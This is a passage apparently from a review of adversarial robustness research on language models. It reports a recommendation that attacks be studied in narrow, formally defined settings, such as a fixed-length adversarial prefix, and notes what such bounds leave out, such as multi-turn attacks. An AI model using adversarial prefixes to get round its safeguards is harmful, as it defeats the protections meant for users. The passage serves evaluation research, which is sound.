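They recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding choose narrower, formally defined problems, like those that ℓ∞ budgets defined for images. For example, a possible problem could allow the attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. With 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 prefixes, which is too many to try but still a well-defined set. Attacked accuracy would again be an upper bound on a definite quantity, provided that researchers also agreed on which answers count as failures. The result would not cover attackers who write a longer prefix or spread their request over several messages.
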